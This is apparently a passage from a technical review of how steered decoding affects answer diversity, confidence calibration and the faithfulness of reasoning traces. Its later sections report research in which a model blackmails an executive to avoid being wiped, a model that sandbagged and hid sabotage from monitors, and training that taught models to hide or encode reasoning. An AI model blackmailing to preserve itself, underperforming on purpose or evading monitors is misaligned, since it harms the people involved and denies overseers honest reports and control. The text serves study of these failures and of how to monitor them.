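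These figures also don't measure variety between prefixes. The problems had success rates of at least 25% when the researchers selected them, and even at 25%, 32 fresh attempts would include a correct answer 99.99% of the time. But 32 continuations of an ordinary 8,000-token prefix included one only 63% of the time, so the prefix had already determined many of the outcomes. If steering pushed every attempt at a problem towards the same kind of prefix, this test would not detect it. A more complete test would run the steered decoder many times from the start of each problem.

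### Indirect evidence from power sampling

Power sampling favours texts to which the model assigns high probability, whether or not they are correct, so its effects on diversity are only indirect evidence about steering by candidate value. But it does look ahead, since the decoder in *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) samples eight continuations for each of eight candidates and uses their probabilities to estimate the future correction.

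Their toy example shows how this can narrow the answers without narrowing the methods. A model adding 2 and 2 starts by planning 40% of the time and by guessing 60% of the time. It reaches the correct answer 95% of the time when it plans and 55% of the time when it guesses.

| Way of sampling | Starts by planning | Answers 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 71% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 16% | 74% |
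| Power distribution, fourth power | 55% | 86% |

The power distribution splits the two methods more evenly than ordinary sampling does and makes the answers more uniform. The low temperature makes the model guess most of the time and hardly changes the answers.

In real tests, power sampling seems to preserve more variety than reinforcement learning. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) plotted pass@k on MATH500 for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Power sampling scored higher than the unmodified model at smaller k and matched it at large k. A version trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, did well with one sample but gained less from additional ones. Ji and colleagues found a similar pattern for their method, which scored higher than the unmodified model for k up to 4 and close to it from k = 8. Similar scores at large k are weak evidence of equal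 diversity, however, because no score can exceed 100%.

Ji and colleagues also counted repeated answers in eight samples for each of 100 problems. The duplicate rate was 58.3% with low-temperature sampling, 62.5% with power sampling and 83.3% after GRPO. If this rate is the share of answers that repeat an earlier one, the methods gave about 3.3, 3.0 and 1.3 different answers per problem. A more accurate model should repeat itself more because correct answers agree, but GRPO's accuracy on MATH500 was only about 3 points higher than power sampling's (78.5% against 75.8%), which is unlikely to explain such a large difference in duplicates. Ji and colleagues give no duplicate rate for ordinary sampling, so we can't tell how much variety power sampling removed.

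Reinforcement learning can reduce the number of questions a model solves as well as the variety of its answers. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that a model eventually solved fewer of its training questions during reinforcement learning than the original model did with the same number of samples. Steering could cause a similar loss in decoding if it kept making the same choices.

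### Sampling less where the model is unsure

Li, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sample Smart, Not Hard* that high uncertainty in reasoning tasks often means that the model can't reliably pick a correct continuation. They therefore recommend sampling less at high-entropy positions, whereas decoders that intervene there rely on those positions offering a useful choice. The paper's simplest rule, Greedy-Threshold, takes the most probable token whenever its probability is below 30% and samples normally otherwise.

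Two other rules set the limits of sampling by estimated correctness. The researchers run the model over reference solutions and record how probable its top choice was at each position and how highly it ranked the token that actually came next. Calibrated-TopK keeps the ranks that were correct at least 5% of the time at a similar level of confidence. Calibrated-ε fits a curve to the same data:

estimated correctness = 10^A · p^B

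Here p is the token's probability, and A and B come from the fit. The decoder keeps tokens whose estimated correctness is at least 5%.

"Correct" here means matching the reference solution, which is very different from candidate value. If the model predicts "Thus" where the reference has "So", that counts as an error even if both lead to the right answer. Even a perfect model of the reference texts would score low at uncertain positions, because a token with a probability of 20% should match only 20% of the time. Low correctness therefore can't show whether the model's predictions are poor or the position has several good options.

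In another experiment, they tested the idea more directly by sampling only at positions where the model's confidence fell within a certain range and using the most probable token everywhere else. Sampling at the least confident positions did not improve the accuracy of a vote and added few new answers. The largest gains came from positions where the top token had a probability of 30 to 60%. Some of this difference may arise because very uncertain positions are rare, so sampling there has few chances to change the output.

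The calibrated rules did well mainly because they removed improbable tokens. On GSM8K, a vote over 32 samples from a half-billion-parameter model was right 38.6% of the time without restrictions. A fixed cut-off that removed tokens below 5% probability raised this to 46.7%, and both calibrated rules reached 47.1%. The estimates of correctness therefore added only 0.4 percentage points over the fixed cut-off.

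Li and colleagues also tested two of the simpler rules on the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. The table shows the results on the 30 AIME 2024 problems, with 32 samples per problem.

| Rule | Correct samples | Different answers | pass@4 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 48.7% | 15.1 | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Greedy-Threshold | 55.2% | 13.3 | 86.7% | 94.0% |
| Fixed cut-off at 5% | 54.9% | 13.7 | 89.3% | 92.6% |

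Greedy-Threshold reduced the number of different answers by 1.8. It also made about two more of the 32 samples correct, and the matching fall in wrong answers could alone account for the drop. With the fixed cut-off, accuracy rose by 6.2 points while pass@32 fell by 0.7, the same pattern as in the two-question example. But 0.7 points is about a fifth of one problem, so the fall may well be chance. Neither rule estimates influence, so these results, too, are only indirect evidence about methods that do.

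### What "confidence" refers to

Calibration is how closely confidence matches the rate of being right. A decoder can estimate confidence from token probabilities, from the share of samples that agree, or from the model's own statement, such as "I am 80% sure". These estimates can differ widely for the same answer.

After steering, even a token's probability is ambiguous. If the decoder always picks the top-scoring candidate, it chooses that token with 100% probability, though the model may have given it only 20%. Using the model's probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because a single forced choice can change the answer while hardly affecting the average log-probability. In a trace of 200 tokens, a token with a probability of 20% lowers that average by only about 0.008 compared with a token the model was certain of.

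The decoding method can also improve this kind of confidence. *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) found that contrastive search gave better uncertainty estimates on average than the other methods tested, because it reduced repetition, which makes a model overconfident. Contrastive search discourages tokens that resemble earlier text and differs from contrastive decoding. The paper tested only methods without random sampling and only two simple estimates based on token probabilities.

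Even without steering, a model's stated confidence can conflict with its choice of answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, tested an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 trivia questions. The answer the model was most likely to write matched the one it was most likely to call correct when asked on only 592 questions. The model also often expressed high confidence in wrong answers.

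### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence c_i in an answer and the result y_i, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't:

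Brier score = (1 / N) · Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

Lower is better for both. The table compares three ways of reporting confidence in ten answers, of which six are correct.

| Reported confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% for every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 90% for correct answers, 20% for wrong ones | 0.14 | 0.02 |

If a model answers correctly 60% of the time, reporting 60% confidence for every answer gives a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) but doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers. Confidence scores that completely separate right from wrong answers can have a worse ECE but a far better Brier score. A test of a steered decoder should therefore report both measures.

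### Agreement on a wrong answer

In the example with 12 and 15, forcing "Thus" makes 90% of the samples end in 15, which is wrong. A decoder that uses the vote share as its confidence would report 90% confidence in 15, for a squared error of 0.9², or 0.81. Without steering, a vote over many samples would give the correct answer, 12, about 53% of the vote, for a squared error of 0.22.

Unsigned influence scores could make a decoder systematically overconfident. Suppose that on every question the most influential token leads 90% of samples to the same answer, but this answer is right on only half of the questions. The decoder's confidence would be about 90% and its accuracy 50%, giving an expected calibration error of 0.40 and a Brier score of 0.41.

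A small change of wording may be enough to shift a model's confidence. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Challenging the Explanation Based on Preceding Tokens*, tested this with prompts about well-known people and subjects. In their main example, a student listens to Einstein's lecture and "learned the theory of", which the model continues with "relativity". They replaced the words before the answer with a paraphrase, "studied the principle of", and measured the change in the answer's log-odds:

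C = log(p / (1 − p))

When C drops by 1, the odds of the answer fall by a factor of about 2.7. For LLaMA 2-7B, the paraphrase lowered C in every sample, and in 82.4% of samples the drop was more than 1. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, C dropped by more than 1 in 52.9% of samples and rose slightly in 11.8%.

They then removed the evidence from the prompt, for example by replacing Einstein with "Lily". For LLaMA, the original wording still raised C by an average of 2.24 compared with the paraphrase, which multiplies the odds by about 9. For the other model, C rose by an average of 3.37 in 58.8% of samples and fell slightly in the rest. The answer could still be unlikely after such a rise. If C was −6 with the paraphrase, an increase of 2.24 would raise the probability from 0.25% to only 2.3%.

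The evidence is limited. All the published percentages are multiples of 1/17, so there were probably only 17 samples or a small multiple of that. Huang and colleagues also kept only texts in which the model went on to write the expected answer. This selects wording that makes the answer likely, so a paraphrase would tend to lower the answer's probability even if nothing unusual were happening. "The theory of" is arguably real evidence for "relativity", because the words often occur together. The suggestion that models may choose such wording intentionally goes well beyond these results.

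Two candidates with nearly the same meaning can lead to different confidence in the same answer, even though neither adds a reason for that answer. A decoder that rewards confidence would favour the wording that raises it. The experiment didn't compare confidence with accuracy, so it doesn't show whether this would make calibration worse.

### Correcting confidence after steering

A developer can recalibrate a steered decoder by running it on questions with known answers, recording how often it is right at each level of confidence and adjusting future reports to match. The decoder that always reported 90% and was right half the time would then report 50%. Its ECE would fall from 0.40 to zero and its Brier score from 0.41 to 0.25. But every answer would have the same confidence, so a user still couldn't tell which ones were wrong. The developer would also have to repeat the process after changing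 the probe, the steering strength or the type of question.

Another option is to steer the answer but estimate confidence from unsteered samples. In the example with "Thus", 90% of the steered samples give 15, but only 47% of the unsteered samples do, so the decoder would report 47% confidence. This removes the false certainty that steering added, but it also ignores real improvements in accuracy. If steering raised the share of correct answers from 20% to 80%, the decoder would still report 20%.

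Reporting agreement both with and without steering avoids having to choose between the two figures. A user who sees 90% with steering and 47% without it knows that much of the agreement comes from the decoder. The difference doesn't show whether steering was justified, and measuring agreement without steering requires extra samples. With 32 unsteered samples, a share near one half has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

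Published tests cover parts of these repairs. Einbinder and colleagues set their safety filter's threshold through a form of recalibration, but this controls how often the filter acts, not how confident a user should be in an answer. The RCTV test measured accuracy and pass@k, which can't show whether any of the three repairs would work.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested a related correction on ordinary outputs. They argue that a model tends to accept a claim about an unfamiliar subject just because the claim is in the prompt. For example, it might give 60% confidence to a person being born in 1980 and also 60% to the same person being born in 1990. Their method, DINCO, asks about each alternative separately and divides each confidence by the total if the total exceeds 100%, which gives 50% for each year here. It gives less weight to alternatives that overlap or don't contradict the original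 claim, then averages the result with the share of samples that agree.

Compared with the best existing method, DINCO lowered ECE by an average of 0.077 on one set of factual questions and 0.092 on a harder set. With 10 calls to the model, it was better calibrated than self-consistency with 100. It might also help after steering, because the model would have to rate the answer 12 as well as 15. But half of the final score comes from agreement between samples, so a developer would probably need to sample without steering. Otherwise, the score would include the steered samples' 90% agreement on 15.

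## Effects on the faithfulness of written reasoning

A steered decoder may give the right answer with well-calibrated confidence but print reasoning that misrepresents where the answer came from. A reasoning trace is correct if its steps and answer are right, coherent if each step follows from earlier ones, and faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Suppose a prompt contains a question about how many jars there are in 3 boxes of 4, along with a note that the answer is 12.

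| Written reasoning | What produced the answer | Correct | Coherent | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 = 12, so 12 | The written multiplication | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 × 4 = 12, so 12 | The note | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 × 5 = 15, so 15 | The written multiplication, after a misreading | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two traces contain the same words, so a reader can't tell them apart. An experimenter could change the written result to 15 and let the model finish. If the model then answered 15, that would suggest it relied on the written step. An answer of 12 would suggest it relied on the note, although it might instead have noticed the error and redone the sum.

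### What the tests measure

The steps of a faithful trace must affect the answer, and the trace must also mention anything else that had a large effect on the answer, such as the note. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) draws a related distinction between tests of the whole trace and tests of how its steps depend on each other.

To check for omissions, researchers add a hint to the prompt and see whether the answer changes and whether the trace mentions the hint. In research cited by *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. To check whether the steps matter, researchers cut the trace short or delete a step to see whether the model needs the missing text, or insert an error to see whether a wrong step leads to a wrong answer. A model might be able to do a sum without writing it down but still copy a wrong result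 from the trace.

*Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which different measures of faithfulness gave different results on the same data. A claim that a decoder makes reasoning more faithful therefore means little unless it specifies which measure was used.

### Why steering might help

A decoder could favour answers that depend on the written steps, as Kim and Kim's metric does when it chooses among finished traces. Suppose the note about the jars is wrong and gives 15. With the steps hidden, the model answers 15 with a probability of 90% and 12 with a probability of 5%. One trace repeats the note, which raises 15 to 95%. Another multiplies 3 by 4, which raises 12 to 80%. The dependence scores are

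log(0.95 / 0.90) = 0.05 for the trace that follows the note

log(0.80 / 0.05) = 2.77 for the trace that does the multiplication

The decoder would choose the second trace, whose answer is correct and depends on what the model wrote.

Some evidence suggests that interventions can change how much a model relies on its written steps. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports training methods that made traces more faithful on arithmetic problems with hints. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), Zhao, Sun and colleagues changed reliance without retraining. They calculated the average difference in activations between steps that affected the answer and steps that didn't, then added this difference to the activations of a step the model had been ignoring. The model often began to use the step. But this method changes activations, whereas most steering methods only choose tokens. The researchers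 also counted it as a success when the model followed an error they had put into the step, so greater reliance made the answers worse in this test.

### Why it might not

A dependence score can reward a mistake that later steps rely on, as in the earlier example of 7 × 8. It can also be lower for a correct trace than for a wrong one. If the note correctly gives 12, the correct trace scores only 0.05 because the model would have answered 12 anyway. A trace based on a misreading of the question scores 2.77 if it raises the probability of the answer 15 from 5% to 80%.

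A faithfulness score can also favour unfaithful traces. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested a standard score on questions that a model answered incorrectly without a hint and differently with one. The score should have been lower for the hint-driven traces, but it detected them at a rate of 0.39 for a Llama model and 0.25 for a Qwen model, where guessing would give 0.5. If these figures are AUCs, a decoder using the score to choose between a hint-driven trace and a genuine one from the Qwen model would prefer the hint-driven trace about 75% of the time.

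Even a good score would not change how much the model relies on its written steps at a given prefix, because steering leaves the weights unchanged. The decoder can only change which prefixes the model reaches. If every trace the model is likely to write justifies the note's answer, choosing the most coherent one produces a more convincing justification.

The text also depends on the decoder's rule. In the earlier example, a decoder that always picks the most influential token writes "Thus" every time. A reader would take "Thus" as a sign that the model had drawn a conclusion, but the decoder chose the word because of a score that doesn't appear in the trace. The trace could become less faithful in this respect even if its steps had more effect on the answer.

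### An experiment to decide between them

To find out which account is right, researchers could give a fixed model questions with misleading hints and generate traces in three ways: by ordinary sampling, by steering towards dependence, and by choosing randomly among plausible candidates at the same positions. They would then alter steps in each trace and sample the rest without steering, so that steering couldn't compensate for the changes. The steering score must not use these tests.

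If steering makes the reasoning steps matter more, altering a step should change the answer more often after steering than after random choices, and the model should follow the misleading hint less often. If steering only selects coherent text, the text's score and readers' ratings should rise while the results of both tests stay the same. To have an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant fall in hint-following from 30% to 20%, a study would need about 290 questions per condition. Yang, Tan, Park and their colleagues measured accuracy in their tests of steering, so their results can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

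### Sentences the model would not have written

The closest evidence on steering a trace comes from *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025). In its main scenario, a model handling email for a fictional company learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is also having an affair, and it sometimes responds with blackmail. In this scenario and another about whistleblowing, the researchers tried to change the outcome by inserting a sentence into the trace that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, suggested an alternative or otherwise encouraged second thoughts.

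Some of these sentences were off-policy, meaning the model would not plausibly have written them at that point. The researchers wrote some by hand and took others from another model's traces or from the same model's traces in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model and kept those with the intended meaning. The on-policy sentences had larger and more consistent effects on the final decision than the off-policy ones, whose effects were small and unstable. Some kinds of on-policy sentence eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing completely.

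The researchers also looked at the text just before and after each insertion to see whether the model ignored the sentence, acknowledged it or changed its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
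| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored off-policy sentences more than twice as often as on-policy ones, but it changed its plan almost as often after the off-policy ones. Much of the difference in final decisions must therefore arise later, perhaps because the model returns to its old plan. In mathematics, the model ignored resampled sentences most often and changed its plan most often after handwritten ones. The on-policy advantage may therefore not extend to mathematics, where researchers have run most steering tests.

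Resampled sentences may differ from handwritten ones in more than probability. The resampled "However, that's speculative" refers to the plan the model has just proposed, while the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could appear anywhere in the reasoning. This more specific content could account for part of the resampled sentences' larger effect.

### Stated reasons and unstated hints

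Macar and colleagues also tested whether the reasons in a trace affect the decision. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 traces that led to blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts for every sentence. Because the model often expressed the same idea again after a sentence was removed, they resampled repeatedly and compared outcomes only for rollouts in which the idea never reappeared.

Statements about self-preservation, such as those in which the model put its survival above ethics, disappeared after about one to four rounds. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by a KL divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003. For an evenly split yes-or-no decision, that is a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 100 rollouts. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had larger effects.

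This result concerns the effect of the written sentences about survival, not the effect of the motive itself. Removing such a sentence leaves the emails about the shutdown in the prompt, so they could still drive the decision. Macar and colleagues describe the result as a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether self-preservation plays a role inside the model. The result does show that a stated reason can be a poor guide to what would change the outcome.

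Something that never appears in the trace sometimes also affects the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the trace and let the model continue.

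The more sentences Macar and colleagues kept from a trace, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Some increase was inevitable because all 40 traces ended in that answer. The more informative result is that the increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small decisions about what to recall and whether to reconsider. Comparing these traces with unhinted ones that reached the same answer could show how much the hint contributed.

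In another test, an 8-billion-parameter model decided whether to interview job candidates whose résumés were identical except for names suggesting different ethnicities and genders. On average, the choice of sentences in the trace statistically accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, although such traces almost never mention this kind of bias. This figure comes from a regression rather than resampling, and the relationship was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. Still, both tests suggest that a trace can carry an influence without disclosing it, and so meet the first condition for faithfulness but not the second.

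### What this implies for forced tokens

A decoder that picks from the model's own plausible candidates is closer to the on-policy method than to handwritten edits. The model might well have written a single forced "But" that had a probability of 30%, but many such choices can add up to an implausible text. If the candidates at each of 64 positions have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, always choosing the least likely one gives a sequence about 10^16 times less probable than a typical sampled sequence. A minimum probability for each token therefore doesn't keep the whole trace on-policy.

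High probability alone may not make an inserted sentence as influential as a resampled one. Macar and colleagues used an agent that could see the model's log-probabilities to write the inserted sentences, and these still had less effect. To change the direction of the reasoning, sampling several complete sentences and choosing one may work better than forcing one word, at least in decision-making tasks.

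The model is also unlikely to reveal that something has altered its trace. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of four large open models and told them that changes were possible. The models often did no better than chance at detecting changes, and otherwise only slightly better, even when the second half of the trace was missing. Without the warning, they consistently performed at chance. When told that one step was different, the models located a deleted or paraphrased step in less than 10% of cases on one benchmark, though they found an irrelevant inserted step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time.

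A forced token is a much smaller change than any of these, so a model would probably not mention it. The token could still have an effect, and the model might not treat it as its own. In the blackmail scenario, models often dropped an inserted idea without commenting on it. Napa and colleagues couldn't test the leading proprietary models, because their developers don't let outsiders insert text into the reasoning.

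### Steps that hardly affect the answer

Even without steering, many written steps have little effect. Zhao and colleagues measure this with the True-Thinking Score, which compares the model's confidence in its original answer before and after small changes to the numbers in a step:

TTS = ½ · (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

The score includes the second term because steps can back each other up. Suppose a step checks an earlier calculation. If the calculation is intact, the model may be 98% confident in the original answer whether or not the check contains an error, so the first change is zero. If the calculation is wrong, the model might be 70% confident in the original answer with a correct check and 10% confident with an altered one, a change of 0.60. The score is the average of the two changes, 0.30. A check that the model ignored in both cases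 would score zero.

Zhao and colleagues call steps with scores of at most 0.005 "decorative". On MATH, these made up nearly 60% of the steps for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. In an earlier account of the research, Zhao, Sun and colleagues reported that 12% of self-checking steps in one model and 21% in another were below the same threshold.

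The score probably underestimates some steps. The method tests a step by changing its numbers, which is a poor test of a plan that has no numbers. It also makes the model answer immediately after each step, so a step that sends the model in a better direction may have no effect on that answer, as in the base-16 problem. "Decorative" describes only a step's effect, so a low-scoring step could still describe a real computation that the model performed without relying on the text.

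Steps can also lose their effect because the model's answer is already determined. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answer from part of a trace: training probes on the activations, forcing the model to answer early, and asking another language model whether the text so far indicated an answer. They call reasoning "performative" when the first two methods predict the answer well before it is apparent from the text.

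On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, the probes could often predict the answer near the start of the trace. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap between the probe's and the text reader's rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227, so its reasoning was still partly performative on hard questions.

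Sudden realizations and changes of direction appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot. This suggests that such passages often reflect real uncertainty, although there was inconsistent evidence that they occurred at the same step as the shifts. This is compatible with the decorative checks that Zhao and colleagues found, because a model can be uncertain about a question and still write a check that has no effect on its answer.

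Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tracked the probability of the correct answer inside nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They counted a model as committed once this probability exceeded 30% and checked whether the answer had appeared in the text by then. Internal commitment and the text matched on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the model kept writing after the internal signal had become stable.

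Replacing the text at those continuation steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing other steps lowered it more. Cutting the trace at a continuation step left accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting at a random step, but this comparison is weaker because continuation steps come after the model has settled on an answer, so a cut there may leave more of the useful reasoning in place. A probability of 30% is also a low threshold for commitment, and the method can't detect commitment to a wrong answer.

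A decoder could use these signals to stop reasoning early. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) ended the reasoning once the answer became stable, which shortened traces by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. Stopping early would also raise the share of steps that affect the answer by removing steps that don't. The remaining steps would have no more influence than before, so an average faithfulness score could improve without any change in how the model uses its reasoning.

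### What readers infer from a trace

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which steps in a model's written reasoning depend on which others. They used reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 grade-school mathematics problems. To measure dependence, they deleted one sentence, kept the others and had the model regenerate the next sentence with greedy decoding. They counted the next sentence as dependent on the deleted one if the regenerated version had a very different meaning.

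Eighty participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered the same 50 questions. For each question, they saw a sentence from a model's reasoning, the beginning of a changed version of it, and four earlier sentences. They then chose the earlier sentence whose removal would cause the change. Only one option was correct, so guessing would give 25%. The participants averaged 29.0%, and nobody scored above 48%. A background in science or technology, experience with AI, and more time on a question didn't help.

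Agreement between participants didn't reliably indicate a correct answer either. On the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same answer, that answer was correct 40% of the time. The model made a larger difference. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen3's, which is below chance.

The test may understate readers' ability. In one question, the target sentence gave the length of each sprint, and the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Removing that remark changed what the model wrote next, but few readers would call it a premise. Removing a sentence that contains the relevant fact may have no measurable effect if the problem also states it. Greedy decoding can also turn a tiny change in probability into a different sentence. The study therefore shows that readers are bad at predicting the effects of deletion, which fits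 the mismatch between written and measured dependencies in *ReasoningFlow*. It doesn't show how well they can identify what determined the final answer.

Readers can see coherence most easily, so if a decoder selects coherent text that has no more effect on the answer, people who read the traces will probably think that faithfulness has improved. Language models may be no better at judging faithfulness from text. When Li and colleagues gave three models only the text, the models agreed closely with each other but assigned 82% of the cases to a different type of mismatch from the one the internal measurements indicated.

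### Consequences for monitoring

Developers have people and other language models read traces for signs of deception, sabotage or other misbehaviour. The blackmail tests suggest that a monitor shouldn't treat a stated motive as the cause of an action, though a stated plan to blackmail someone is still a good reason to intervene. The hint tests suggest that when a trace doesn't mention an influence, the monitor shouldn't take that as evidence that there was none. Models may also disclose some influences more readily than others. *Lie to Me* cites a test on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

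Steering could remove some of the signs that monitors look for. A decoder that favours confident or coherent text tends to avoid hesitations, contradictions and abandoned plans, which might have alerted a reader. A safety score computed on the reasoning could steer the model away from writing about a harmful action without preventing the action. No experiment described here has tested this for decoding, but it follows from how these methods choose text.

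Monitoring is becoming harder even without such a decoder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that monitors can learn less from Astra's reasoning than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being caught and sometimes hid sabotage. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports significantly lower monitorability at most output lengths.

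OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which the model was instructed to evade. Astra also violated security and safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. OpenAI doesn't attribute the decline to steering, but adding a steered decoder to a model like this would give developers one more reason to doubt that the trace shows what the model was doing.

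### Steering a fixed model and training on its traces

Optimising a trace for a score carries different risks in decoding and in training. Decoding doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can't learn to satisfy the score. If a decoder samples n complete traces and returns the one with the highest score, any kind of trace becomes at most n times as likely as before. With 16 samples, a misleading trace that the model writes once in a million attempts would be returned at most 16 times in a million.

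Steering individual tokens has no such useful limit. Forcing a token with a probability of 1% can make the texts that begin with it 100 times as likely, and these increases multiply when tokens are forced at many positions. The model still doesn't adapt to the score over time.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) summarises evidence that training against a monitor can teach a model to stop writing about unwanted behaviour while still engaging in it. In some experiments, the model learned to encode its reasoning. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) found that reasoning became less transparent in two of its three training environments when the reward depended only on the task. Adding the monitor's score to the reward reduced transparency in all three.

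Some training objectives avoid this effect. A different, information-based reward in the same research preserved monitorability, and the methods in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* made traces more faithful in that paper's test. The outcome seems to depend on what the reward measures and how easily a model can earn it without doing what the developer wants.

If a developer trains a model on steered traces, the model learns to write text that the decoder would have selected, including text that scores well because of flaws in the score. Zhao and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on traces from which they had removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps. Accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while the average length fell from 732 to 488 tokens, a reduction of one third that the paper describes as 66%. The comparison covers only accuracy and length, so it doesn't show whether the shorter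 traces were more faithful. A developer who trains on selected traces would need to repeat the faithfulness tests on the new model.

### Recording what the decoder did

The evidence suggests two precautions, though the research described here hasn't tested either. The first is to record every intervention, including its position, the candidate tokens, their original probabilities and scores, and the token the decoder chose. A reader could then see, for example, that "Thus" had a probability of 20% and that the decoder chose it because of its score. Readers could use the record to explain the decoder's contribution to the trace, but not the model's.

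The second is to keep an unsteered trace for the same prompt. If it reaches a different answer or contains a warning sign that the steered trace lacks, a monitor can investigate. Reusing the sampler's random noise, as in the counterfactual method of Chatzi and colleagues, would help keep the two traces similar until the steering makes a difference. One unsteered trace may not be enough. If a warning sign appears in 30% of unsteered traces, a single trace will lack it 70% of the time, while at least one of ten independent traces will contain it 97% of the time. High-stakes uses may justify the compute for the extra samples.
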